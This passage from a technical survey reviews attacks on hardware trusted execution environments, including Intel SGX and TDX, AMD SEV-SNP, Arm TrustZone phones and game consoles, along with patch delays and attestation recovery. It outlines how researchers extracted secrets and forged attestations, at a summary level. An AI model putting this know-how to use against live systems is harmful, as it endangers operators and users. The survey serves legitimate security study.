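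Blockchain networks that let anyone join are the most exposed, because their operators are strangers and the networks use TEEs so that members do not have to trust one another. Chuang and colleagues found that such projects often dismissed physical attacks as needing controlled laboratories and expensive equipment. One of their targets was BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that uses TDX and processes millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. According to the forum post, the test ran on a non-production copy.

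### What can change and what needs new chips

The start-up check still helps against BadRAM, and customers can confirm through attestation that an AMD server has passed it. It does not protect against an interposer that is activated only after the server is running, or against DDRop, which does not use duplicate addresses.

Intel recommends TDX's cryptographic-integrity mode, which stores a check value with the data so that the processor can detect tampering. Intel lists the mode for fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and says it can help against attacks like Battering RAM. The list does not include the third-generation servers on which researchers demonstrated that attack. In this mode, DDRop can no longer tamper with another customer's virtual machine, but it can still forge the identity of the attacker's own virtual machine. The processor can use the check value to confirm that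 it once wrote the data, but not that the data is current. The mode should also do little against TEE.fail, because that attack's interposer does not alter data.

Other remedies try to establish where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the TDX report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component that records what software a machine started. The cloud provider issues the module's certificate, so a client can confirm that both pieces of evidence come from the same physical machine in the provider's data centre. The team built a working version on Google Cloud servers. Intel has published a related scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for it had not shipped when the forum post appeared, apparently in the first half of 2026. By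 then, Microsoft's Azure was already including its own endorsement in its attestation, but Google's TDX and SEV-SNP attestation still lacked one.

*TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, proposes that organisations vouch for machines across different types of TEE. Some blockchain projects now check a server's location or accept only processors on an approved list.

All these schemes let a client reject a server in a stranger's basement, but they require the client to trust the operator again. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the data centre as a trusted third party, assuming that a cloud company would lose more from damage to its reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers. That is a reasonable assumption about a large company's commercial interest, but a government order can override that interest, and a proof of location would not reveal that this had happened.

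No update can restore freshness on existing servers. The encryption engine is part of the processor, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change it. A TCB recovery would not help either, because there is no repaired version to move to, so vulnerable machines still attest as up to date. A new design would have to vary the encryption at every write and check the counters across a terabyte of memory, without slowing the server too much. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a subject for further research. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel discontinued client SGX partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

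## Phones and game consoles

Phones and game consoles have longer records than server TEEs. Arm's TrustZone, the TEE in most phones, has been part of Arm's application processors since 2004. Console makers, unlike Intel and AMD, have to treat the owner as the attacker, because the owner can open the case.

### Software errors in phones

TrustZone divides a processor core into a normal world, which runs Android, and a secure world, which Android cannot read. Chip and phone makers supply the secure world's software, which includes a trusted kernel and trusted applications, small programs that check fingerprints, store keys or enforce copy protection on films. All this software belongs to the trusted computing base.

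Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems*, analysed 207 bug reports published between 2013 and mid-2018. The reports covered secure-world software from five main suppliers: Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro, which maintains the open-source system OP-TEE. Of these, 124 came from CVE databases, the public registers of vulnerabilities, and the rest from Samsung's own database, academic papers, online reports and OP-TEE's source code.

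The researchers sorted the problems into architectural weaknesses, implementation errors and hardware issues. Their table of implementation errors, which are mistakes in software, adds up to 187 reports, or about 90 per cent of the total. In 121 of these, the software failed to check its inputs or outputs properly, with 62 in trusted applications and 52 in trusted kernels. Another 51 were functional errors, such as wrongly configured memory protection, and the last 15 involved badly timed operations or leaks through a program's running time.

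Cerdeira and colleagues rated 53 of the 124 CVE entries (43 per cent) as critical, compared with 15 per cent of the Linux entries for the same period. Qualcomm had 92 of the 124, but they warn that this may only reflect more diligent reporting by Qualcomm. AMD's published firmware raises the same difficulty for comparisons between server products.

An error in a single trusted application could endanger the whole phone. In 2016 a researcher took control of the trusted application for Widevine, Google's copy-protection system, on Qualcomm's platform. Qualcomm's trusted kernel let any trusted application reach Android's memory, so he could take over Android. He could also take over the trusted kernel, because it did not check the memory addresses that trusted applications passed to it. The secure-world systems also lacked many defences that ordinary operating systems had adopted years earlier.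 For example, none of the five systems loaded its kernel at an unpredictable address, a standard way to make memory errors harder to exploit.

The study describes attacks that exploit hardware flaws in caches, the branch predictor and memory chips, including one that recovered a 256-bit private key from the key store of a Nexus 5X phone. CLKSCREW, published in 2017, made a processor miscalculate by pushing its voltage and clock frequency beyond their limits. Plundervolt used a similar weakness against SGX two years later.

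The 90 per cent figure counts reports, so it probably understates the importance of hardware. A supplier may file dozens of entries for small programming errors, while a single paper on a shared cache can apply to every phone with the affected processor. The figure is also a poor measure of how often TrustZone breaks in the sense used for servers, because some of the 187 errors exposed everything in the secure world and others only one application. The delay before the first break would also mean little, since the oldest exploit in the study's list of representative attacks, from 2015, broke Qualcomm's software and not the 2004 hardware design.

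### Old trusted applications that phones still accept

After a supplier fixes a trusted application, the old version's signature remains valid. An attacker who controls Android can therefore load the old version and exploit the known flaw, unless the phone keeps a counter of the lowest version it will accept. This is called a rollback attack. The original SEV had a similar weakness, because attackers could reinstall old firmware on AMD's secure processor.

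Busch, Mao and Payer (2024), in *Spill the TeA*, measured how well phones prevent this. They extracted 35,541 copies of trusted applications from 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models and searched them for 37 publicly known vulnerabilities. The phones came from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together had more than 65 per cent of the Android market.

Researchers found 2,582 vulnerable copies of applications, and a raised version counter blocked one in only 22 cases. On the newest firmware, 29 of the 51 models still accepted at least one application with a known flaw. The other 22 were not necessarily safer, because 16 of them belonged to groups for which the researchers knew of no vulnerable application to test. BeanPod, a system Xiaomi uses on phones with MediaTek chips, had no version counter in its application format.

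Busch and colleagues confirmed the result on real devices. On a fully updated Samsung S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A, they loaded an old trusted application and took control of its execution. The application they loaded on the Redmi was copied from another model and had never been part of the Redmi's firmware.

Raising a counter can also show attackers that the old version had a serious flaw, as it did when Samsung raised the counter for one copy-protection application on its A10 phone. Samsung did not raise the counter on the S10, A40 or S20, whose versions of the application shared the same code. When companies used the counter to block a vulnerable version, they did so on average 99 days after publishing the flaw.

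Later phones have better protection against rollback. Samsung's S21 and S22 raise their counters regularly, and Samsung told the researchers that rollback prevention applies to models released after the S22. It could not extend the fix to the older phones they had reported, because the change had required a large update to its internal infrastructure. Google's Pixel 6 and later phones no longer load trusted applications at runtime. The applications are part of the signed firmware, so an attacker cannot substitute an old one, but Google gave up support for applications from other companies.

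In *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp exploited an old version of a trusted application on a fully updated Xiaomi Redmi phone, although the current version was no longer vulnerable. They then used a flaw in BeanPod to reach the highest privilege level in the secure world. They also described an error that stems from the industry's shared programming standard for trusted applications, so phones from several makers can have it. According to the speakers, attackers who control Android's kernel can choose among known flaws on most devices.

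No later study has updated the count of 207 on the same basis, and Cerdeira's 2024 doctoral thesis still uses it. Niu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Trust Is Insecure*, found insecure coding in 61 of 241 open-source projects that use SGX or OP-TEE, but they studied developers' habits, not the software on phones. New flaws continue to appear in the public registers. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists memory corruption in a trusted application (*CVE-2025-47346*, 2026), and Croatia's national response team, CERT.hr, lists a flaw in outdated TrustZone code that outside software can trigger (*CVE-2025-47366*, 2026).

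*TrustedFirmware op-tee Vulnerabilities*, an automated tally by the website Radical Notion, lists 29 CVE entries for OP-TEE since 2017, while the 2020 study found three up to mid-2018. Even 29 is probably an undercount, because only three of the 40 OP-TEE bug reports in the 2020 study came from CVE databases and 36 came from reading the source code. Outsiders cannot make the same check for closed systems.

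### Four consoles

A console's security is meant to stop the owner from running software the maker has not approved, especially copied games. The console checks each program's signature before running it. The boot ROM, a small program fixed in the chip, runs at power-on and makes the first check. On several consoles, a hypervisor then controls what the games and the operating system can do.

In the table below, "break" means the first public attack to defeat the boot ROM or the hypervisor. The dates for the Xbox 360, PlayStation 3 and Switch are the commonly reported ones.

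| Console | On sale | First break | Delay | What it needed | Did a hardware revision close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Xbox 360 | November 2005 | December 2006 | 13 months | An altered game disc and certain software versions | Not needed; Microsoft fixed it by update in January 2007 |
| Sony PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 | 38 months | An opened console and its option to run Linux | Newer models already lacked the Linux option, which Sony then removed from older ones by update |
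| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | Physical access and a USB connection | Yes, in consoles made from about mid-2018 |
| Microsoft Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 148 months | An opened console and precisely timed changes to the chip's voltage | Reports limit the attack to the original model |

The delays would be shorter if attacks on the operating system counted. Researchers demonstrated control of the Switch's operating system in December 2017, less than ten months after the console's release. In 2024 a researcher published an attack on the kernel that runs apps on the Xbox One. The attack did not defeat the hypervisor or the boot ROM, but counting it would cut the Xbox One's delay to less than 11 years.

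Fixing one vulnerability did not always keep a console secure. In 2011 the Reset Glitch Hack, a hardware attack, broke the Xbox 360's security again. Nintendo's revised Switch had a corrected boot ROM, but by 2020 people were selling add-on chips that defeated its security by disturbing the processor's voltage. At the end of 2010, a group called fail0verflow showed that a mistake in how Sony signed PlayStation 3 software let outsiders calculate the signing keys.

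Markus Gaasedelen presented the Xbox One attack at the RE//verse security conference in 2026. His abstract, *Hacking the Xbox One*, explains why earlier attempts were of limited use. Each layer of the console's software had its own protection, and the encryption keys changed with new versions, so breaking one version did not help an attacker decrypt or run the next. Only the boot ROM was outside this scheme, because Microsoft could not replace it.

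The Xbox One attack needed hardware and many attempts. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that each attempt had roughly a one in 10,000 chance of success even with good settings, and that finding those settings took up to millions of restarts. A successful attempt gave Gaasedelen control before the console had checked any software, so he could decrypt the firmware and bypass all later checks. No update can fix the flaw in consoles already sold. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the attack impractical for widespread use.

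The boot ROM belonged to the Platform Security Processor, a separate Arm-based processor on a custom AMD chip. AMD's EPYC server chips have a secure processor of the same kind, but AMD's threat model excludes voltage attacks on it. Microsoft could not exclude these attacks for a console, and its boot ROM included random delays and other defences designed specifically against them.

### Why the Xbox One lasted

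One possible reason is that a console has a single purpose, so its most sensitive code can be small. The Xbox One's boot ROM holds about 19 kilobytes of executable code. The core of Qualcomm's secure-world software took up 1.6 megabytes on the phone that Cerdeira and colleagues examined, and Busch and colleagues counted 187 different trusted applications on Samsung's phones. The comparison is loose because the boot ROM is only the first stage of a longer boot process. The Switch's boot ROM was also small and had one job, but it contained a serious error.

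Separate hardware may have helped too. Unlike an SGX enclave, the Xbox One's security processor runs apart from other programs. Cerdeira and colleagues say that separate processors with their own memory reduce sharing and help prevent side-channel attacks. Their 2020 comparison listed no known exploits for Apple's Secure Enclave or Google's Titan M chip, which are both separate. But it did list exploits for Intel's Management Engine, which also runs on its own processor. AMD's secure processor has not kept SEV-SNP safe either.

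For years the Xbox One ran only officially signed games and older compatible titles, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*. This left attackers with fewer places to start than on a cloud server, which runs whatever its customers and operator choose. The PlayStation 3 gives some support to the idea that such restrictions slow attackers, because its first break started from the Linux system that Sony let owners install. However, the Xbox 360 and Switch also ran only approved software, and both were broken in about a year.

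Researchers may also have had less reason to attack the Xbox One. It sold relatively poorly, and many players preferred the PlayStation 4. From 2016, owners could switch it into a developer mode and run their own programs within limits, which removed one common motive for breaking a console. The PlayStation 3 fits this explanation, since fail0verflow's work followed Sony's removal of Linux. However, TweakTown reports numerous failed attempts to hack the Xbox One, and OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever", Has Finally Been Hacked* suggests that Microsoft's boast about the console's security encouraged hackers.

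Four consoles are too few to separate these explanations. All four had a single main purpose, and three of them barred outside programs, so neither feature alone can account for the Xbox One's survival. It differed from the others in several ways, including its defences against voltage attacks, changing keys, weak sales and developer mode. Microsoft could also draw on its experience with the Xbox 360. In a 2019 talk, the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen described how his team had improved on earlier Xbox consoles (Pure Xbox (2026)). A fair test would need another console with similar defences and much higher sales, or one with similar sales and weaker defences.

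## From disclosure to repair

Microsoft could not repair the Xbox One's boot ROM because no update can change it. Most flaws in Intel's and AMD's server products are in microcode or firmware, which the manufacturer can replace after sale. But the repair has to reach each machine through other companies.

### The route through the BIOS

A processor loses its microcode updates when it is switched off, so at every start either the BIOS must reload them early or the operating system must reload them later. For SGX, the timing determined whether a machine could prove that it had a fix.

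Intel gives each microcode version a security version number and raises it after fixing a flaw. Under Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), SGX's original attestation scheme, the processor derived its keys from this number before the operating system started. Microcode loaded by Windows or Linux therefore came too late, as van Schaik and colleagues explain. It could close the leak, but the machine still attested as GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE. A repair that a remote client could see had to go through five steps:

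1. Intel wrote new microcode and gave it to computer and motherboard makers.
2. Each maker built it into a new BIOS for every affected model and tested it, since a bad BIOS update can damage a motherboard.
3. The owner downloaded the BIOS, installed it (usually by hand) and restarted the machine.
4. The BIOS loaded the microcode, with its higher version number, before the processor derived its keys.
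5. Intel carried out a TCB recovery.

Operating-system updates were often quicker. For six SGX vulnerabilities disclosed between 2018 and 2020, Microsoft released Windows updates within a week in three cases and after 50 to 83 days in the other three. None of these updates could restore a machine's attestation status.

Intel could also delay the last step, enforcing fixes through attestation. It had planned to start enforcing its first package of 2022 fixes on 19 July of that year, but postponed this with the goal of enforcing them by 18 April 2023, citing feedback from partners and faults on some products. *Unexpected EPID-based Attestation response for some products*, a forum notice by the Intel moderator Sahira_Intel, describes one such fault. Some machines with every fix installed and hyper-threading switched off, as Intel recommended, received the attestation response for machines with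 hyper-threading still on.

### How long manufacturers took

Van Schaik and colleagues measured the time from public disclosure of a flaw to the release of a BIOS containing the fix. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The manufacturers' notes were inconsistent, so the researchers searched the files for microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first fix for one of six SGX vulnerabilities on a particular device.

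The median time from disclosure to repair ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the median manufacturer took 52 days. Some products had a fix before the flaw became public, while others waited many months. These manufacturers did not cause all of the delay. Intel publicly released its fix for the flaw behind CacheOut three months after first acknowledging the problem.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers assumed that every product that could receive a fix had received it by the end of the survey, and did not estimate how many never did. Half of the fixes they found were available within the median of 52 days, but the share of affected products fixed by then could be well under half. Some delays may instead be overstated, because manufacturers sometimes delete old updates and the earliest surviving fix for a device may not have been the first.

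The study measured only when a fix became available, because the researchers could not see which BIOS versions owners had installed. They suspect that many machines never received the updates, since installing a BIOS is a manual job that mostly advanced users attempt. For a home computer, the delay until a fix is installed could easily be several times 52 days.

For comparison, the researchers cite a study of software vulnerabilities in general, in which 78.8 per cent had a fix by the day of disclosure. They also measured how long manufacturers took to include any new microcode in a BIOS, whether or not it fixed a security flaw. The median was 61 days for Intel's microcode and 98 days for AMD's. They leave the reason for the gap to later work and suspect that their method exaggerated Lenovo's AMD figure of 1,043 days.

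### Secret Network and PowerDVD

Because of the delays, companies that relied on SGX had to either reject machines without the latest fixes and lose many of their users, or accept them and risk their secrets. Van Schaik and colleagues examined one service that accepted vulnerable machines because they still passed Intel's attestation, and another that knowingly accepted out-of-date machines.

Secret Network is a blockchain that hides its users' transactions by processing them inside SGX enclaves. In October 2022 its tokens were worth about $150 million. All its enclaves share one 32-byte secret, the consensus seed, from which they derive the keys for every transaction. The seed had not changed since the network launched in September 2020. A new machine could join by passing attestation, and the existing enclaves then sent it the seed.

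ÆPIC Leak and its attack code became public on 9 August 2022, but Intel said in its advisory only that a TCB recovery was planned. Vulnerable machines could still join the network. The network's documentation specified a type of server processor that the ÆPIC Leak researchers had not attacked directly, so its community believed that the flaw did not apply. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a Rocket Lake server and found that it was vulnerable and that the network accepted it. Genkin and Garman said in *SGX.Fail*, a talk about the study, that joining cost one of the network's tokens, then worth less than a dollar. The researchers extracted the seed and could have decrypted every private transaction in the network's history, but they decrypted only their own.

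They told the network's developers on 1 October, and the developers stopped all new registrations on 4 October. Vulnerable machines had therefore been able to join for 56 days after disclosure. On 2 November the developers began readmitting processor types without the flaw. Machines that had been vulnerable could return after the TCB recovery of 29 November if they had the new microcode.

An attacker had to join the network by 4 October but could extract the seed months or years later, because each new machine kept an encrypted copy on its own disk. Operators who had joined in good faith with vulnerable machines could do the same. According to SGX.Fail, the developers estimated that 4 per cent of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That estimate excludes machines that were prepared but not registered on the blockchain, and there is no way to know whether someone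 else had already taken the seed.

An attacker with the seed could read balances and contracts but could not steal ordinary funds or create tokens, because the network's designers had kept those functions independent of SGX. They had been less careful about privacy. One key protected everything, and the network's documentation said that most attacks on TEEs "happen within research labs". Van Schaik and colleagues recommend that such services use several separate keys, admit machines by invitation and plan for the next flaw. The network could also have stopped registrations automatically as soon as ÆPIC Leak became public.

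CyberLink's PowerDVD, the only licensed program for playing 4K Blu-ray discs on PCs, accepted machines that attested as GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE because CyberLink could not expect ordinary home users to install BIOS updates. This left PowerDVD open to nearly every published attack on SGX, and SGX.Fail expected CyberLink to keep accepting such machines.

Van Schaik and colleagues used a stolen attestation key to obtain disc keys from CyberLink's server. They also documented the secret copy-protection scheme and outlined how to remove a film's encryption. CyberLink's decision not to refuse most PCs was commercially reasonable, since its player would otherwise have had few buyers, but it meant that SGX provided little protection for the keys.

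Genkin and Garman attribute part of the problem to Intel's single attestation service. Secret Network needed Intel to reject vulnerable machines immediately and services like PowerDVD needed as much time as possible, but both had to follow the same schedule.

Repairing the machines did not undo the exposure in either case. A blockchain keeps its encrypted transactions permanently and anyone can copy them, so the old seed will still decrypt the old records even if the developers replace it. Blu-ray discs already in shops or homes also keep their original encryption. A TCB recovery does not reveal whether someone has copied the data a client sent before it.

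### Repairs on a running server

Intel's newer attestation scheme, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), is designed for servers and removes some of these delays. Intel (2021) describes how an SGX server's operating system can load new microcode, close all enclaves, update the security version number and restart the enclaves. The server's attestation then reflects the repair without a new BIOS.

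Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists 24 groups of flaws from the company's TCB recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026. Eleven of them affected the fifth-generation Xeons, the first that Intel sold with TDX to all customers.

| Repair needed on fifth-generation Xeons | Groups of flaws | New BIOS needed? |
|---|---|---|
| New TDX module | 7 | No |
| Microcode loaded by the operating system | 1 | No |
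| Microcode or start-up code in the BIOS | 3 | Yes |

The first two kinds of repair need support from the host's software, and without it the server has to restart. Most of the improvement for TDX comes from Intel's decision to put so much of the design into a replaceable program. On third-generation Xeons, which have SGX but not TDX, two of the four groups that applied still required a new BIOS.

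Errors in Intel's attestation data can also delay recovery. In mid-May 2025 its service began requiring a BIOS update for a flaw that microcode loaded by the operating system was enough to fix. Owners who had followed Intel's instructions could not get the best attestation result if their clients requested the newest data. Intel planned to correct this for the first processors on 8 August, about 12 weeks later, according to another moderator (Scott_R_Intel, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*).

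The change in customers probably matters as much as the change in technology. Cloud companies employ people to update their servers and often receive fixes before disclosure, while PowerDVD depended on millions of individuals to update their own computers. No study has repeated the 2022 measurements for servers, so how quickly cloud companies install fixes is unclear.

### Recovery schedules since 2022

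Clients of Intel's newer scheme can request new reference data early or wait for the default. The table compares Intel's three most recent recoveries with the one for ÆPIC Leak, when EPID had one schedule for everyone.

| Recovery | Flaws public | Rejection with early data | Rejection by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| ÆPIC Leak | 9 August 2022 | 29 November 2022 on the first platforms | Same date |
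| Recovery 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| Recovery 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| Recovery 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

The exposure window has fallen from 112 days to none for clients that request early data, and has risen to a year for the rest. Recovery 21 most likely includes the debug-mode flaw from Google's second review of TDX, which became public in the same month. If so, until February 2027 a client with the default setting will accept servers that still have this flaw.

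The default has become more lenient over time. According to *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), a post for the confidential-computing company Fortanix, old and new reference data used to overlap by at most six weeks. The overlap grew to as much as six months for the March 2024 recovery and to 12 months for the November 2024 one. During the overlap, a cloud company could give a client the older data, and a client that relied only on Intel's signature could not tell that it was old.

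Fortanix reported this problem to Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing signed numbers that identify the newest data. The protection works only if the client's software checks these numbers. Fortanix sells a service that does this, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent, but Intel confirms the 12-month gap.

Intel's stated reason is to give customers more choice (Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*). This addresses Genkin and Garman's complaint, since a service like Secret Network can now reject unrepaired machines immediately while others wait. But clients have to know that the choice exists, and many probably keep the default. In a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, which Unmitigated Risk cites, 84 per cent of IT leaders called checking attestations their main difficulty in adopting confidential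 computing.

AMD does not appear to publish a comparable schedule. A client of SEV-SNP can set its own minimum firmware version and enforce it immediately once AMD has said which version contains the fix. For StackWarp, that took six weeks. Each client therefore sets its own exposure window, and there is no common date from which to measure whether the window has shortened.

### When attestation cannot show the repair

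All these schedules assume that the version numbers in an attestation are true. In February 2025 Google disclosed a flaw in AMD's microcode updates, CVE-2024-56161, that undermined this assumption. AMD processors are supposed to load only microcode that AMD has signed, but the signature check used an insecure hash function, so an attacker with control of the server could make the processor accept other microcode.

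The flaw was in the mechanism AMD uses to deliver many of its other repairs, so an attacker who can load their own microcode could in principle undo those repairs. According to Shen and Qin, AMD responded to this and similar flaws by issuing new firmware and microcode with higher version numbers, so that clients could reject machines running older versions. This works only if an attacker cannot forge the version numbers.

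In May 2026 Shen and Qin showed that an attacker can forge them on EPYC Milan, AMD's first SEV-SNP generation. They started from a flaw in Milan's boot ROM that AMD had briefly described in a 2021 bulletin. AMD cannot change the boot ROM, and Milan still accepts old bootloaders, so the flaw remains usable on every chip. AMD had instead raised the bootloader's version number, so that an attacker who loaded old firmware received only the keys for old versions, which an up-to-date client would refuse. Shen and Qin confirm that this remedy worked as intended against the 2021 flaw on its own.

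Their second step defeated the remedy. Milan keeps the root value for all its attestation keys in fuses inside the chip. The bootloader cannot read those fuses but can write to the fuse area, and Shen and Qin used this gap to recover the root value in two ways. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released. A Milan server that lacks every fix since 2021 could therefore attest as fully updated. The attack needs control of the server's software but no physical access, so it falls within AMD's threat model.

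Shen and Qin reported the first step to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the second on 8 April. AMD delayed publication of the first until 12 May because it also affects some Threadripper PRO workstation chips. On the second, AMD replied on 29 April that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. The attack does depend on that flaw, but AMD's reply does not address the new finding. AMD's remedy for the old flaw still let attackers use it, on the understanding that this would reveal nothing about newer versions, and the fuse gap removed that protection.

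Most of the researchers' proposed remedies change the boot ROM, the fuse hardware or the way the chip derives its keys, so they apply mainly to future processors. AMD had already blocked the first step of the attack in Zen 4 and Zen 5, which also check the firmware after decrypting it. Shen and Qin did not test whether those chips have the fuse gap. Clients of existing Milan servers cannot rely on the firmware version in an attestation report. They can refuse the whole generation, or accept only chips they know belong to a provider they trust.

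### Flaws that need new silicon, and chips past support

Intel likewise lists processor circuitry and key fuses as the parts of its trusted computing base that it cannot update. These parts include the Gemini Lake root key and the memory encryption that the interposer attacks exploit. Some fixes also need extra protection in the enclave's own code, and Intel notes that its attestation data cannot show whether the developer has added it.

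A manufacturer can revoke the certificates for stolen attestation keys. The TEE.fail researchers had set up a bot that produced false attestations with a genuine Intel key, and Intel updated its revocation lists so that these would fail. Intel asked clients to check that their list dated from after 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. A client with an older copy would still accept the false attestations, as would the checking tool that came with the bot. Revocation also works only when the manufacturer knows that a key has been stolen.

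Repair also ends when a chip's support ends. From the first TCB recovery after the chip's servicing lifetime, Intel gives it no positive attestation result, whatever its owner has installed. This keeps clients that request early data from relying on a processor that nobody is checking. Clients that use the default data presumably learn of the change a year later, and a service that accepts out-of-date machines, as PowerDVD did, can go on accepting the chip indefinitely.

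## Rates, delays and kinds of flaw compared

How long a known flaw stays unfixed depends largely on manufacturers and owners. Determining whether newer products have fewer flaws requires the same counting rule for every product family.

### The counting rule and the yearly list

Three rules turn the definition of a break used so far into a yearly count:

- Attacks on the same weakness count once, at the date of the first publication. RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout are therefore one entry, MDS.
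- A break counts once for its product family, however many processor generations it affects.
- Attacks that need access to the hardware have their own column, because manufacturers exclude them and several affect more than one family.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, Ozment and Schechter merged closely related flaws reported within a few days of each other. They found that the hardest judgement in their data was whether related reports were one flaw or several.

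The table names every break that meets these rules. A dash means that the product was not yet on general sale.

| Year | Intel SGX | AMD SEV and SEV-ES | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Software total | Physical attacks, any family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | Foreshadow | SEVered | – | – | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | SA-00219, MDS, Plundervolt | Fixed attestation key | – | – | 4 | 0 |
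| 2020 | CacheOut, CrossTalk, Platypus | 0 | – | – | 3 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0 | Start-up measurement | 0 | – | 1 | VoltPillager, voltage attack on Milan |
| 2022 | MMIO Stale Data, ÆPIC Leak | 0 | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | Downfall | 0 | CacheWarp | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | BadRAM |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | RMPocalypse | 0 | 1 | Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | StackWarp, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Milan root key, Mior, Skyfall | Debug mode | 7 | DDRop |
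| **Total** | **10** | **3** | **8** | **1** | **22** | **7** |

The 2019 entry for SEV is the extraction of its fixed attestation key through old firmware. The 2021 entry is a flaw in SEV-ES that Li and colleagues describe. AMD's secure processor did not properly include the memory addresses of a guest's start-up code when measuring it. A host could therefore rearrange that code without changing the measurement, then run malicious code in a guest that passed attestation. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have no column because the attacks described so far went through the CPU.

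The breaks came in two waves. Nine became public from 2018 to 2020, seven of them in SGX. Five followed from 2021 to 2024, and then eight in 2025 and 2026, seven of them in SEV-SNP. The 2026 count covers only part of the year.

Several cases were borderline. The list includes Platypus, although it infers keys from power readings, and BreakFAST, largely because of AMD's own description. It excludes five others. CacheQuote (2018) recovered a secret of SGX's attestation protocol, but it threatened the protocol's privacy and did not forge signatures. PMFault (2023) disturbs the processor's voltage through a server's power-management circuits, so it falls between a software and a physical attack. Heckler and WeSee (2024) depend on how the guest's operating system handles interrupts. The flaw in AMD's microcode signatures (2025) mainly gives an attacker a way to undo other repairs. Including all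 five would raise the software total from 22 to 27 and add two breaks in 2024, which currently has none.

The reported extraction of the Gemini Lake wrapping key is also excluded, because it needed physical access and there is little public evidence for it. Attacks whose success depends on the protected program, such as CipherLeaks and TDXRay, are excluded by definition.

### What the catalogues cover

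The older entries rest mainly on published catalogues, which overlap little. The survey by van Schaik and colleagues covers only SGX. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) covers both Intel products and is written for software architects who need to defend an application. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks* is an unfinished list kept by Enarx, a software project for running programs in TEEs. *KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali and colleagues, 2026) lists the leaks that the paper's experimental enclave design would stop.

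| Catalogue | Products | Latest date | Size | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Schaik and colleagues | SGX | 2023 | 29 kinds of attack | AMD, TDX |
| Li and colleagues | Server TEEs | 2024 | 52 rows for Intel and AMD | TrustZone, TEEs built only in software |
| Kisand and Randmets | SGX, TDX | 28 February 2025 | No numbered list | AMD |
| Enarx | SGX, SEV | 2019 | 9 attacks | SEV-SNP |
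| Allaqband and colleagues | Enclaves of several makers | 2026 | 12 leaks | Timing side channels |
| Cerdeira and colleagues | TrustZone | Mid-2018 | 207 bug reports | Server products |

None of these lists includes a hardware attack published after February 2025, so the yearly table's most recent entries come from individual papers and manufacturers' advisories. TrustZone is not in the yearly table. Its record consists mostly of bug reports about many suppliers' software, and nobody has sorted them by whether they exposed everything in the secure world.

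The catalogues were compiled for different purposes, so their sizes are not comparable. Nine of the 12 leaks listed by Allaqband and colleagues come from bugs in the protected software. The other three come from hardware, including a register in Apple's M1 chip that let two ordinary programs communicate. None of the 12 appears among the 22 breaks above. Foreshadow, the best-known attack on SGX, is not on their list because their design does not address timing channels.

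Of the nine attacks Enarx lists, only Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SEVered meet the counting rule. One of the others hides malicious code inside an enclave, which misuses SGX without breaking it. Enarx also dates Load Value Injection to March 2019, a year too early, which matters in a count by year.

Kisand and Randmets list what they added in each edition. In February 2025 they added four attacks, namely Heckler, TDXdown, PowSpectre and one that uses malicious signals. None is a clear break under the rule. Between the January 2024 edition, which added Downfall, and the February 2025 edition, attacks on Intel's products kept appearing, but the count of breaks did not change.

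### Advisories and vulnerability identifiers

Manufacturers' own lists of flaws are much longer than the yearly table. Intel's TCB recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026 covered 24 groups of flaws, while the table has one software break of an Intel product for that period.

Most of the difference arises because an advisory does not require a demonstrated attack. Google, Microsoft and Intel confirmed 21 vulnerabilities in their three reviews of TDX, and only the debug-mode flaw led to a public attack on hardware in use. Some advisories also describe harm to something other than the protected program. Intel says one issue from its review with Microsoft affected the integrity of ordinary hypervisors on servers with TDX.

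The lists also leave out attacks that the break count includes, such as WireTap and Battering RAM, for which Intel planned no identifier.

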